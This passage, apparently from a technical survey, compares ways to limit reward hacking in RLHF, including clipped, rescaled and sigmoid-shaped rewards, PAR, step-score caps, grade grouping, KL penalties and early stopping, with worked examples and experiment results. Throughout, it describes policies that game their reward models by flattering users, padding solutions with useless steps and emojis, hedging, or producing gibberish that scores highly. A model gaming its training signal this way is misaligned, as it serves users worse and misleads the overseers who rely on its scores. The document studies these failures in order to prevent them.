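Developers can avoid choosing a fixed ceiling by calculating the limits from the scores that have come up in training. With mu for the running mean and s for the running standard deviation, the three common versions are

clipping: min(max(r, mu − s), mu + s)

mean-and-deviation rescaling: (r − mu) / s

min-max rescaling: (r − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

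Clipping removes scores that are unusual compared with the rest. The developer chooses the width of the band of allowed scores, and Fu and colleagues tested one that extends one standard deviation either side of the mean. The two kinds of rescaling are meant to keep rewards on a steady scale, so that the same beta and learning rate work for different reward models. Their main setting is how far back the running figures reach.

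Clipping can fail because the band moves with the policy's scores. Suppose a policy has drifted until half its answers are good ones scoring 3 and half are exploits scoring 10. The mean is now 6.5 and the standard deviation 3.5. Once the running figures catch up, the upper limit, one standard deviation above the mean, is 10, and clipping no longer lowers the exploits' scores.

Mean-and-deviation rescaling does not limit scores. Dividing every score by s has the same effect as multiplying beta by s, apart from a shift that Z(x) absorbs. Min-max rescaling keeps scores between 0 and 1, but it is also linear, so it preserves the exploit's large lead. In the worked example, it gives ordinary answers 0, good answers 0.22 and the exploit 1. At beta = 0.1, the ideal policy then produces the exploit 92% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the sigmoid, which also keeps scores between 0 and 1. With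 min-max rescaling, a single outlier also pushes all the other scores close together, which Wang, Lin and colleagues give as a likely reason for the method's uneven results in their tests.

### Scoring an answer by its chance of winning

Centring removes the arbitrary offset by subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. The difference is called the centred reward, and its sigmoid is the predicted probability that the new answer would beat the reference answer.

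Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, build a training target on this probability. They call an answer good if it would beat the reference answer, and they want the policy to write what the reference model would write if it gave only good answers. By Bayes' rule, each answer's probability should then be proportional to reference(y | x) × P(good). In the formula for the ideal policy at beta = 1, exp(score) stands in the place of P(good), so the score has to be the logarithm of P(good):

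log-sigmoid of the centred reward = log sigmoid(r − r_ref)

The log-sigmoid curve rises almost in a straight line when an answer is much worse than the reference and levels off at zero when it is much better. Suppose one answer would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Few readers would notice the difference, but training on raw scores at beta = 1 multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by 10, compared with 1.01 for the log-sigmoid.

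The main choice is the reference answer, which should be good but achievable by the policy. For harmlessness, the team used variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers per prompt and set the reference score, r_ref, near the 85th percentile of their scores. If r_ref is too low, the reward levels off before the policy has learned much. If it is too high, the curve is almost straight over the scores that matter, so it does not restrain them.

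The team trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on conversations from Anthropic. Policies trained on the transformed scores won more often than those trained on raw scores at every KL divergence tested. This held whether the winners were picked by a larger reward model or a prompted PaLM 2 model, although the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data and could share some of the first one's biases. The policies also made less use of two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. Centring alone made no difference, as expected from the mathematics. The log-sigmoid without centring did worse than raw scores, since a fixed reference of zero means something different for each prompt.

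The transformed scores also require a smaller beta to reach the same KL divergence. Comparing the two methods at equal beta would therefore make the log-sigmoid look better than it is, because its policy would have moved less.

The logarithm is also useful when several reward models each measure a different quality. Suppose answer A has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while B has 45% and 99%. A and B have the same total raw score, but adding log-sigmoids instead favours A. If the two judgments are independent once the prompt and answer are fixed, that sum is the log of the chance that an answer beats the reference on both qualities, which is 81% for A and about 45% for B.

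Fu and colleagues leave out the logarithm. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), uses the win probability itself, averaged over M answers from the reference model:

PAR reward = average over m = 1 … M of sigmoid(r − r_ref,m)

The policy starts as the reference model, so its centred rewards begin near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. Early improvements therefore raise the sigmoid's output a lot, and later ones raise it less and less. The developer chooses how many reference answers to use. One per prompt worked about as well as ten, but using none gave much worse results.

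For the same reference answer, PAR and the log-sigmoid treat high scores almost identically. Raising a score from 4 to 5 points above the reference adds 0.011 to the reward under either. Raising a poor answer's score from 5 to 4 points below the reference adds 0.99 under the log-sigmoid but only 0.011 under PAR. PAR therefore keeps rewards within a narrow range but does little to improve the very worst answers.

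The paper supports PAR with two theorems. The first limits the variance of the total reward to 1/(1 − gamma)², where gamma is a discount on later rewards, but it requires gamma to be less than 1 and the experiments set it to exactly 1. Even without the theorem, the variance of PAR's own part of the reward is at most 1/4, because that part is always between 0 and 1. The second theorem proves that updates are steadier when the reward is the win probability than when it is a random win or loss drawn with that probability. It assumes that the predicted win probability is the right thing to maximise, which is false when a scorer overrates an exploit.

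Researchers also disagree about the best curve between the limits. Wang, Lin and colleagues prove that, if the reward model is correct, the best reward between 0 and B is a step that gives B to answers above a threshold and 0 to answers below it. The threshold equals the average value of the resulting policy's answers. Their example is a language model that gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, for a user who values these at 1 and 2. Using those values as scores at beta = 1 raises the neutral answer only to 23%, but exaggerating them to 0 and 3 raises it to 69%. In practice, they soften the step into a sigmoid. GPT-4 judged the results better than or tied with those from raw scores in 66.8% of comparisons, though these tests steered a fixed model rather than training one. If the scorer wrongly rates an exploit above the threshold, the step gives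 it the same maximum reward as good answers.

### How the methods performed in training

Fu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, comparing PAR with seven alternatives. They used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on two sets of conversations, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Four of the alternatives were the clipping, rescaling and log-sigmoid methods described above. The other three change the reward model itself. WARM averages the parameters of several reward models, ODIN learns a separate score for length and discards it, and Reg penalises large scores while the reward model is training.

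DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, judged the answers against those of the starting model. Without any treatment, the average score kept rising while the win rate collapsed. One user asked for slides on microchips in aerospace and got a reply about "adaptive aeronautical nebulae". Scores also rose while win rates fell with ODIN, Reg, clipping, mean-and-deviation rescaling and the log-sigmoid. WARM, min-max rescaling and PAR avoided this pattern throughout the first epoch (one pass through the training prompts). The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, for the policies trained on UltraFeedback. A rate of 50% means no change from the starting model, and the length-controlled figures correct for the judge's bias toward long answers.

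| Method | Win rate after one epoch (%) | Length-controlled, after one epoch (%) | Length-controlled, best checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.4 | 0.1 | 70.5 |
| ODIN | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.0 |
| Reg | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.4 |
| Mean and deviation | 0.1 | 0.0 | 69.9 |
| Clipping | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.6 |
| Log-sigmoid | 53.8 | 47.6 | 72.2 |
| WARM | 63.2 | 60.7 | 70.0 |
| Min-max | 70.9 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
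| PAR | 75.4 | 70.8 | 69.4 |

The paper claims that PAR beats its competitors by at least 5 percentage points, but its reported lead over min-max rescaling is 4.4 points, or 3.8 with length control. The last column comes from the checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) that did best on a separate test during the first epoch. By that measure PAR has no advantage, and even untreated PPO produced an equally good model before collapsing. PAR's final policy also did slightly better than its supposed best checkpoint, so differences of about a point probably mean little.

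PAR's main benefit is that it gives developers much more time to stop training before reward hacking sets in. During a second epoch of training, min-max rescaling and WARM deteriorated, while PAR kept a high win rate. But Fu and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is unavoidable if training goes on long enough.

The guarantee derived earlier can't explain PAR's success. With beta set to 0.005 and rewards between 0 and 1, it allows an answer to become exp(200) times as common, which is effectively no restriction. PAR more likely works by giving the policy little extra reward for very high scores and by keeping the critic stable. The log-sigmoid's failure here, after its good results with PaLM 2, fits the second explanation, since its rewards have no lower limit. But the log-sigmoid runs also used a higher reference score than PAR, and the experiment didn't test the effects of these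 two differences separately.

The team also compared the reward model's predicted win rates with the judge's verdicts. For the methods that only reshape the scores, the two matched well until the predicted rate reached about 80%, after which the actual win rate fell. For a single comparison, 80% corresponds to a centred reward of about 1.4 points. An overseer who has trustworthy verdicts to compare with can use a check like this to help choose a ceiling.

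These results come from a single 2-billion-parameter policy and one automated judge, which may share preferences with the reward model. The results also depend on the training algorithm. GRPO, a popular alternative to PPO that has no critic, samples a group of answers to each prompt and standardises their scores by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This cancels any linear rescaling of the scores. The team found no reward hacking in their GRPO runs, with or without PAR, although PAR did slightly better late in training.

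Standardising can also undo much of the effect of a smooth cap. Suppose four of five answers in a group score 5 points above the reference and the fifth scores 10 points above. PAR shrinks the gap between them from 5 points to less than 0.01. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which has shrunk in the same proportion, so the fifth answer ends up 2 standard deviations above the mean, as it would with raw scores. A hard ceiling below both levels would make all five rewards equal and remove the incentive to favour the fifth answer.

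### Rewards for each step of a solution

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Capping each score is not enough, because the policy can raise its total by adding steps. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The reward combined a reward for correct final answers with the sum of the step scores, each of which could be at most 1. The model learned to add a long series of useless steps after its working, some of them a single word or an emoji. Each earned perhaps 0.1 or 0.2, and one solution received a total reward of 146.

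Their two remedies limit the total. With r_k for the score of step k, K for the number of steps and eta for a threshold,

Clip: reward for step k = min(r_k − eta, 0)

Delta: reward for step k = r_k − r_(k+1), except that step K − 1 gets r_(K−1) and step K gets 0

Clip gives zero reward for a satisfactory step and a penalty for a weak one. The developer chooses the threshold, eta, so that most steps get zero. Delta has no threshold to choose. When its rewards are added up, the intermediate scores cancel and only the first step's score remains.

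If a solution's five steps score 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, the plain sum is 3.9, Clip with eta = 0.7 gives −0.1, and Delta gives 0.9. Adding 50 filler steps that score 0.2 each raises the sum to 13.9 and lowers Clip to −25.1, but leaves Delta at 0.9. Clip's total has no lower limit, so it could also discourage solutions that need many steps. Delta avoids this and still gives guidance along the way, because the total from any step onwards depends on that step's score and on whether the final answer is correct.

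On the MATH benchmark, the model got 24.9% of problems right before training and 30.6% after training on correct answers alone. Adding the plain sum of step scores cut accuracy to 11.2% after one epoch. With standardised step scores, accuracy rose to 29.7% after two epochs and then fell to 12.4% after five. Final accuracy was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both. Clip and Delta prevented the collapse, but the step scores added less than one percentage point to the accuracy from training on correct answers alone. The team tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters.

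The 2026 survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes a later approach that replaces the sum of rewards with their minimum. The value of an unfinished solution is then the lowest reward still to come, so extra steps can't raise it. The survey also warns that every added reward component gives the policy something new to exploit.

### Penalising large scores while the reward model is training

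Developers can also discourage extreme scores while training the reward model. The Bradley-Terry loss never reaches zero, so when labellers always order a pair of answers the same way, widening the gap between the two scores always lowers the loss a little further. A reward model computes each score by multiplying a list of internal numbers, the hidden state, by a fixed set of weights, so it can widen the gap by producing larger hidden states. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, identify excessive variation in the size of these states as the main reason reward models do badly on unfamiliar prompts and answers.

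Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization adds a penalty when the scores in a training batch don't sum to zero. It applies to a whole batch the idea that Eisenstein and colleagues applied to each pair. The developer has to choose the penalty's weight, since a heavy penalty interferes with learning the preferences. With this penalty, a reward model with 8 billion parameters improved by more than 5% on RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates content from style. A policy trained against that model wrote answers that were 40% shorter, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by 7%. The penalty doesn't limit any single score, because 100 and −100 also sum to zero.

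Reg, one of the methods that failed in the comparison by Fu and colleagues, penalises large scores by adding 0.005 × (r(winner)² + r(loser)²) to the loss. For a pair with unanimous labels, the total loss is lowest at a gap of about 3.9 points, so the penalty stops scores on the training data from growing without limit. The policy trained against this reward model still won none of its AlpacaEval comparisons after one epoch. Both penalties act only on the answers in the preference data, so the reward model can still give an enormous score to an answer unlike any of them.

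## Why a cap does not correct wrong rankings

A cap limits how much a policy can gain from a very high score, but it hardly changes how the answers rank. If a reward model scores flattery above honest advice, it usually still does so with a cap, and training still moves the policy towards flattery.

### The order of the answers

A transformation is strictly increasing if a higher score always produces a higher result. The sigmoid, the log-sigmoid and linear rescaling are all strictly increasing, and so is centring, because it subtracts the same number from the score of every answer to a prompt. Suppose a reward model gives three answers to one prompt scores of 1, 4 and 9, and the reference answer scores 2. PAR turns these scores into 0.27, 0.88 and 0.999. This changes the gaps between the scores but not their order, so best-of-N returns the third answer with or without PAR, even if that answer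 is an exploit.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the average true value of best-of-N answers in terms of ranks alone:

value(N) = integral from 0 to 1 of Q(u) × N × u^(N − 1) du

Here u is the share of the language model's answers to the prompt that score lower than a given answer, and Q(u) is the average true value of answers at that rank. The formula depends on the scores only through their ranks, so no strictly increasing transformation of the scores can change the result. As N grows, the formula puts more weight on the top ranks. At N = 64, about half of the selected answers come from the top 1%. A reward model that is wrong only there can pass an ordinary accuracy test and still select bad answers. Gui and colleagues prove that the average true value of the selected answers can fall as N rises only if Q falls somewhere.

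A hard ceiling is not strictly increasing, because it gives all answers above it the same score. Best-of-N must then choose among them some other way, such as at random. In reinforcement learning, the tie means that an exploit no longer earns more reward than a good answer, but neither does an excellent answer. Wang, Lin and colleagues blame this lost distinction for the cases where capping did worse than raw scores in their steering tests.

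### A wrong ranking below the ceiling

The exploit in the earlier example scored 10, far above any good answer, so a ceiling of 3 removed its advantage. Many errors are much smaller. Suppose the reference model gives three kinds of answer to a request for feedback on a business plan:

- Ordinary answers have a probability of 0.85, a score of 1 and a true value of 1.
- Good answers have a probability of 0.10, a score of 2.5 and a true value of 3.
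- Flattering answers have a probability of 0.05, a score of 3 and a true value of 0.

A cap of 3 changes none of these scores. At beta = 0.1, the ideal policy gives each kind of answer in proportion to its reference probability times exp(score / 0.1). Dividing these weights by exp(30) leaves 0.85 × exp(−20), or about two billionths, for ordinary answers, 0.10 × exp(−5) = 0.00067 for good answers, and 0.05 for flattering ones. Flattering answers therefore make up 0.05 / 0.05067, or 98.7%, of the policy's answers, and good answers make up 1.3%. The average true value falls from 1.15 before training to 0.04, even though no score exceeds the cap.

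A smooth curve slows this down. With an ordinary answer as the reference, PAR gives the three kinds of answer rewards of 0.50, 0.82 and 0.88, and flattery's share at beta = 0.1 drops to 41%. But flattery still has the highest reward, so its share rises again as beta gets smaller, reaching 92% at beta = 0.02.

No cap can solve the problem completely. In the ideal policy, the ratio of flattering to good answers is the starting ratio, 0.05/0.10 or one half, multiplied by the exponential of flattery's reward lead divided by beta. A cap can shrink that lead to zero but can't make it negative, so flattering answers always remain at least half as common as good ones. The best average true value any cap could achieve here is 2.00, compared with 3.00 for a policy that gives only good answers.

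Best-of-N has the same difficulty. It returns a flattering answer whenever the sample contains one, and the average true value of its answers is 3 × 0.95^N − 2 × 0.85^N. This rises from 1.15 at N = 1 to 1.45 at N = 7, then falls to 1.13 at N = 17 and 0.11 at N = 64. Applying PAR or any other strictly increasing curve to the scores does not change these figures. A smaller N would help because it limits the search for high scores.

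Real reward models don't always fail at the top ranks. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of a reward model and a task whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or coding. A larger N made the answers worse in only a few cases, all in code generation. However, programs can't check for flattery, so this result offers little reassurance about feedback on business plans.

### Choosing the limit

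In the flattery example, a lower cap helps because flattery is the highest-scoring kind of answer. The table shows the ideal policy at beta = 0.1 under different caps. The average is of the raw scores, before capping.

| Ceiling | Ordinary (%) | Good (%) | Flattering (%) | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 1.25 | 1.15 |
| 1.5 | 3.7 | 64.2 | 32.1 | 2.61 | 1.96 |
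| 2.5 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2.67 | 2.00 |
| 2.7 | 0.0 | 21.3 | 78.7 | 2.89 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 98.7 | 2.99 | 0.04 |

A ceiling of 1 makes all the rewards equal, so the policy learns nothing, while a ceiling of 3 has no effect. Raising the ceiling from 2.5 to 2.7 more than doubles the share of flattery and removes two-thirds of the true value. The average score rises steadily from the top of the table to the bottom, so an overseer who watched only the scores would choose the worst ceiling.

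Finding the right limit therefore requires some measure of true quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how its researchers set the limit for constrained PPO, which trains a policy to raise its score only up to a chosen point. They trained policies without a KL penalty and plotted the scores against those of a gold reward model. They repeated this several times and used the most conservative limit. Outside an experiment, nobody has a gold reward model, so human judgments or a stronger AI judge would have to replace it, and these would have errors of their own.

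Designers who use a smooth curve must make similar choices about where it rises and where it flattens. Fu and colleagues tried a steep sigmoid with its midpoint at 3 instead of zero. The policy learned slowly at first, because the curve is almost flat where training begins, and reward hacking appeared later. Fu and colleagues don't settle how quickly the curve should flatten. No curve adds information about which answers are better, which may explain why PAR didn't improve the best checkpoint.

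A single cap also has to cover prompts with different ranges of scores, because centring removes the offset between prompts but not the difference in spread. Good and bad answers might differ by 10 points on a factual question but by only half a point on a request for a poem. A cap of 2 points above the reference would erase many real differences between answers to the factual question and have no effect on the poem.

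*InfAlign* (2024) avoids this by replacing each score with its percentile among the reference model's answers to the same prompt. Percentiles always lie between 0 and 1, keep the answers in the same order, and don't change under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, so an overseer can use the same limit for every prompt. But they also preserve wrong rankings. In the flattery example, with ties counted as half, the percentiles are 0.425, 0.90 and 0.975, and flattery's share at beta = 0.1 is still about half. Even when all the answers to a prompt are equally good, percentiles turn tiny random differences in their scores into an even spread from 0 to 1.

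### Capping the parts of a sum

Capping can change the order when developers add several rewards together. Suppose one reward model scores how pleasant an answer is and another scores its accuracy. A flattering answer gets 6 for pleasantness and −1 for accuracy, and a good answer gets 2.5 and 2. The flattering answer wins on the raw total, 5 to 4.5. A strictly increasing curve applied to the total would keep it ahead, and a ceiling of 3 on the total would produce a tie. But if developers cap each reward at 3 before adding, the good answer wins 4.5 to 2.

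Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested this idea with helpfulness and harmlessness, using the sum of log-sigmoids described earlier. This sum produced better answers than a sum of raw scores, both in best-of-N and in reinforcement learning at low KL divergence. Reward hacking is rare in those settings, so they attribute the gain mainly to the better way of combining the two rewards.

A curve with a lower limit can hide a serious fault. Suppose a dangerous answer has centred scores of 3 for helpfulness and −10 for harmlessness, while a cautious answer has 0 and −1. The raw scores add up to −7 for the dangerous answer and −1 for the cautious one, so the cautious answer correctly ranks higher. Applying a sigmoid to each score before adding gives 0.95 and 0.77, which reverses the ranking. Log-sigmoids, which have no lower limit, give −10.05 and −2.01 and keep the cautious answer ahead. Capping the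 parts also works only if at least one reward model penalises the fault. If both give flattery high scores, changing how the scores are combined won't help much.

### Grouping scores into grades

Viswanathan and colleagues propose discretization as a remedy for errors within the limits of a cap. It groups answers with similar scores into grades and gives every answer in a grade the same reward. This targets the low specificity they found in popular reward models. Unlike a hard ceiling, discretization can merge scores anywhere in the range.

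To decide which gaps are meaningful, the method estimates how uncertain each score is. It uses Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the reward model several times on the same answer while switching off a random 2% of its units. The researchers use four runs and take the standard deviation of the four scores. They then treat the score as the centre of a bell curve with that spread. For two answers with scores r_i and r_j and standard deviations s_i and s_j, let m = r_i − r_j and s = sqrt(s_i² + s_j²). The probability that the true gap between the scores is less than a tolerance, delta, is

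P(gap < delta) = Phi((delta − m) / s) − Phi((−delta − m) / s)

where Phi is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. The algorithm merges the closest answers first and forms a grade only if this probability exceeds a chosen threshold for every pair in it. It then numbers the grades from lowest to highest and uses the numbers as rewards.

Suppose each score in the flattery example has a standard deviation of 0.4, the tolerance is 1 and the threshold is 80%. The probability that two scores are within the tolerance of each other is 81% for good and flattering answers, so they share a grade. It is 19% for ordinary and good answers and 4% for ordinary and flattering ones, so ordinary answers get a lower grade. At beta = 0.1, ordinary answers almost disappear, and good and flattering answers keep their starting ratio of two to one. Flattery falls from 98.7% of answers to a third.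 Grouping can't reduce it further, because good and flattering answers in the same grade get the same reward.

The result depends heavily on the settings. With a tolerance of 0.9, the probability for good and flattering answers drops to 75% and they get separate grades. Grouping then makes the original error worse, because flattery leads by a full grade instead of half a point, and its share at beta = 0.1 rises to 99.99%.

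Viswanathan and colleagues chose the tolerance and the threshold for each reward model using 13 handwritten prompts on which they had marked the equally good answers. For the two Skywork models, the tolerance was 10 points. On the Wimbledon question, the first Skywork model's scores for two doubles champions and two players who hadn't won were all within 6.5 points of each other, so all four would most likely end up in the same grade.

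Dropout also can't detect every kind of error. It measures how much a score varies when parts of the network are missing, but a reward model that has thoroughly learned to favour flattery may give flattering answers high scores in every run. According to the paper, developers usually train reward models without dropout, so the spread is only a rough guide to uncertainty. Using 12 runs instead of four made no difference to the results.

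### What the theorem assumes

Viswanathan and colleagues prove that grouping can achieve perfect discriminative ability and perfect specificity together. The average of these two measures is then 100% at any tolerance smaller than one step of true quality, while raw scores can reach at most 83%. The proof makes several assumptions:

- An answer's true quality is either good or bad.
- As in the earlier calculation, errors are spread evenly over less than half a step in either direction.
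- The dividing line between the grades lies exactly halfway between the average scores of good and bad answers.

Because the errors are small, every good answer already scores higher than every bad one. The theorem therefore shows how to remove meaningless differences from a correct ranking, and it does not cover a scorer that ranks flattery above good advice. The overseer also has to know where the halfway line is.

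A version with bell-curve errors allows some wrong rankings. If rho is the step divided by the standard deviation of the errors, the two grades have

discriminative ability = Phi(rho / 2)²

specificity = 1 − 2 × Phi(rho / 2) × Phi(−rho / 2)

At rho = 4, grouping has a discriminative ability and a specificity of about 95.5% each. Raw scores at zero tolerance have a discriminative ability of 99.8% and a specificity of zero, so grouping gives up some correct rankings for many more ties. Grouping has a higher average of the two measures at every tolerance below one step, though at the least favourable tolerance its advantage shrinks towards zero as the errors become very small compared with the step. This version assumes that errors are random and equally large for good and bad answers, which is not true if the model consistently prefers flattery.

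Gui and colleagues show that best-of-N can do worse than choosing at random when the errors are not equal. If the errors are largest for the worst answers, most of the very highest scores belong to bad answers, even when the errors follow a bell curve.

On the Ties section of RewardBench 2, grouping raised specificity for all four reward models that Viswanathan and colleagues tested. Specificity rose from 45.2% to 50.4% for Skywork V2 and from 41.4% to 78.5% for GRM, another open reward model. But discriminative ability fell from 98.1% to 96.0% for Skywork V2 and from 97.0% to 82.6% for GRM. The share of prompts on which every right answer outscored every wrong one fell much more, from 88.2% to 67.7% for Skywork V2 and from 83.3% to 35.3% for GRM. Clipping the most extreme 20% of scores raised specificity for one of the four models and lowered it for the other three.

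### Training on grades

Viswanathan and colleagues first tested grouping on a reward model with a known fault. They built preference data in which most pairs favored following instructions and the rest favored hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". When hedging pairs made up 20% of the data, the policy trained on raw scores hedged constantly and became worse at following instructions. One policy answered a riddle with "casino", then gradually filled its reply with "possibly". Grouping reduced the hedging and preserved most of the policy's ability to follow instructions. Clipping worked well when hedging pairs made up 10% of the data, but they call it "disastrous" at 20%. A cap can apparently work when a fault is weak but fail when the same fault is stronger.

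They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, with GRPO against four public reward models. Half of the 60,000 prompts came from real conversations and half from mathematics and instruction-following datasets. The policy received only the reward model's scores, with no separate signal for whether an answer was correct. They used two values of beta, with three random seeds for each, and tested the policies on IFEval, which checks precise instructions, GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and the harder MATH benchmark.

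Grouped scores did better than raw scores by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and the paper counts the other 14 as unchanged. The table shows accuracy on MATH, averaged over the three seeds. The model scored 47.2% before training.

| Reward model | Raw, beta 0.01 (%) | Grouped, beta 0.01 (%) | Raw, beta 0.05 (%) | Grouped, beta 0.05 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
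| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

Grouping helped most with ArmoRM, where training on raw scores did severe damage. The policy still ended below its starting accuracy, so grouping mostly limited the harm. With Skywork V2, the strongest of the four on RewardBench 2, grouping lowered the average at both values of beta. The fall to 33.4% comes from one run in which the policy answered example questions from the prompt instead of the actual question. The paper doesn't count this as a regression because the three runs vary so widely, but a developer who trains only once could not ignore it.

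Grouping protects against a weak reward model and increases the running time by only about 15%. These experiments used only one language model and one training algorithm, and they give little reason to use grouping with a strong reward model.

### Whether training needs a wide spread of scores

Caps and grades both reduce differences between scores, and some researchers argue that training needs those differences. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's score and the policy's average score for that prompt. If all the likely answers score about the same, the training algorithm has little reason to make one more probable than another. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

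(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Squeezing all the scores into a tenth of their original range divides the variance by 100 and makes this minimum time about 4.6 times as long, if nothing else changes. The result applies to true quality as well as to the proxy reward. A scorer that ranks every answer correctly can therefore train a policy more slowly than a scorer that ranks many answers wrongly. Best-of-N, however, uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate scorer is always the best choice for it.

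Razin and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with ArmoRM's scores standing in for true quality. They trained five proxy scorers, which correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers. They also made a perfectly accurate scorer by compressing ArmoRM's scores while keeping their order, much as a smooth cap would. This scorer's reward variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the proxies, and it raised true quality more slowly than less accurate scorers did. After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true quality, though across only a handful of scorers.

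In the first few epochs, training on some proxies worked better than training on ArmoRM's own scores. With longer training, the gains from these proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed because of reward hacking. In another test, with public reward models, the one with the highest variance raised proxy reward the most but did not raise true quality the most, because it was inaccurate.

Viswanathan and colleagues reply that the source of the variance matters more than the amount. Differences between answers of unequal quality help the policy learn, and differences between equally good answers give it something to exploit. They concede that grouping may slow learning and lower the best result a policy can reach. With GRPO, all the answers in a group may get the same grade, and the policy then learns nothing from that prompt.

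Their distinction doesn't cover wrong rankings. In the flattery example, the three kinds of answer all differ in true value, so by this rule all the variance should help. At first it does, because the most common mistake the policy can correct is giving an ordinary answer instead of a good one. At beta = 1, the average true value rises from 1.15 to 1.32. As beta falls further, the policy has few ordinary answers left to replace, and the outcome depends on how much higher flattery scores than good answers.

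Ranking errors therefore differ in how much harm they do, depending on the policy and how far training goes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proposes measures of accuracy that give more weight to the errors most likely to harm training. For policies based on Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these measures usually predict the results of training better than ordinary accuracy does. Their correlation with those results can still be weak, so an overseer can't rely on these measures alone to decide which wrong rankings are safe to leave.

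## Keeping the trained model where the scores can be trusted

Nobody can tell in advance which of a scorer's wrong rankings will do harm, so developers also limit how far the policy can follow the scores. They can keep the policy's answers close to the kind the scorer learned to judge, or give less weight to scores that a slightly different scorer would contradict.

### Charging for distance

The standard control is a KL penalty, with a weight, beta, that the developer chooses. The same beta lets the policy move different distances with different scorers, so developers often set a target for the KL divergence instead. The training program then raises beta when the divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below.

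Neither number is easy to choose. At 10 nats, a typical answer from the policy is about 22,000 (exp(10)) times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. A 200-token answer reaches 10 nats if each token adds only 0.05 nats on average, so a target that suits one-line replies may be too strict for essays.

A penalty can also slow the decline in quality without preventing it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write summaries and graded it with a larger gold reward model. With the penalty's weight, beta, at 0.001, the gold score collapsed. With beta at 0.01, it peaked at a KL divergence of around 100 nats and then fell.

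The penalty falls short partly because it measures distance from the reference model, while the scorer is most reliable near its own training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* argues that the region near the reference model only partly overlaps with the region where the scorer is reliable. If so, a tight penalty rules out good answers that the scorer could judge, and loosening it admits strange answers that the scorer can't. In the paper's experiments with several penalty strengths, the gold score began to fall at distances where a method based on the scorer's training data was still improving the policy.

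The measured distance depends on another setting that is easy to overlook. Training software estimates the KL divergence from the log ratio of each sampled answer, log policy(y | x) − log reference(y | x). A few answers have enormous ratios that make the estimate unstable, so developers often clip the log ratio to between −tau and tau. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, show that a small tau reduces the noise but adds an error that more samples can't remove. To balance the two, they suggest clipping this fraction of the answers:

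2 × [ sqrt(log(4/delta) / (2n)) + sqrt(log(4/delta) / (2nK)) ]

Here n is the number of prompts, K is the number of answers to each, and delta is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. With four answers per prompt and a delta of 5%, the rule clips 14% of the answers for 1,000 prompts and 1.4% for 100,000.

This rule is meant to produce an accurate estimate and does not account for exploits. Once an answer's log ratio passes tau, the penalty for giving that answer stops rising, however common the answer becomes. Clipping therefore weakens the penalty on the answers whose probability has risen most relative to the reference model. An overseer should read a sample of the clipped answers before relying on the penalty to limit them.

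### Stopping early and holding scores at a target

Early stopping leaves the reward unchanged and limits how long training lasts. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple but expensive version in which the overseer collects fresh human ratings at intervals and stops training when they decline. The overseer has to decide how often to check, how many ratings to collect and how large a decline should end training. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the win rate from 60% to 55%, at the usual 5% significance level, the overseer needs about 1,500 comparisons per check. With far fewer, the overseer will often miss a real decline or stop because of noise.

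Stopping also ends training for all prompts at once, although answers to some may already be getting worse while others are still improving. And it can only return a policy the run has already produced. In the summarisation experiment by Ono and colleagues, even a perfectly timed stop would have given a lower gold score than a method that discounts unreliable scores during training.

Several reward models make the timing harder, because each may stop being a useful guide at a different point. Moskovitz and colleagues use the term "proxy point" for the score at which true quality peaks, and they train the policy to reach each reward model's proxy point without going past it. In one version, with theta_i for the target of reward model i, training tries to

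minimise KL(policy, reference), subject to: average score from reward model i = theta_i, for every i

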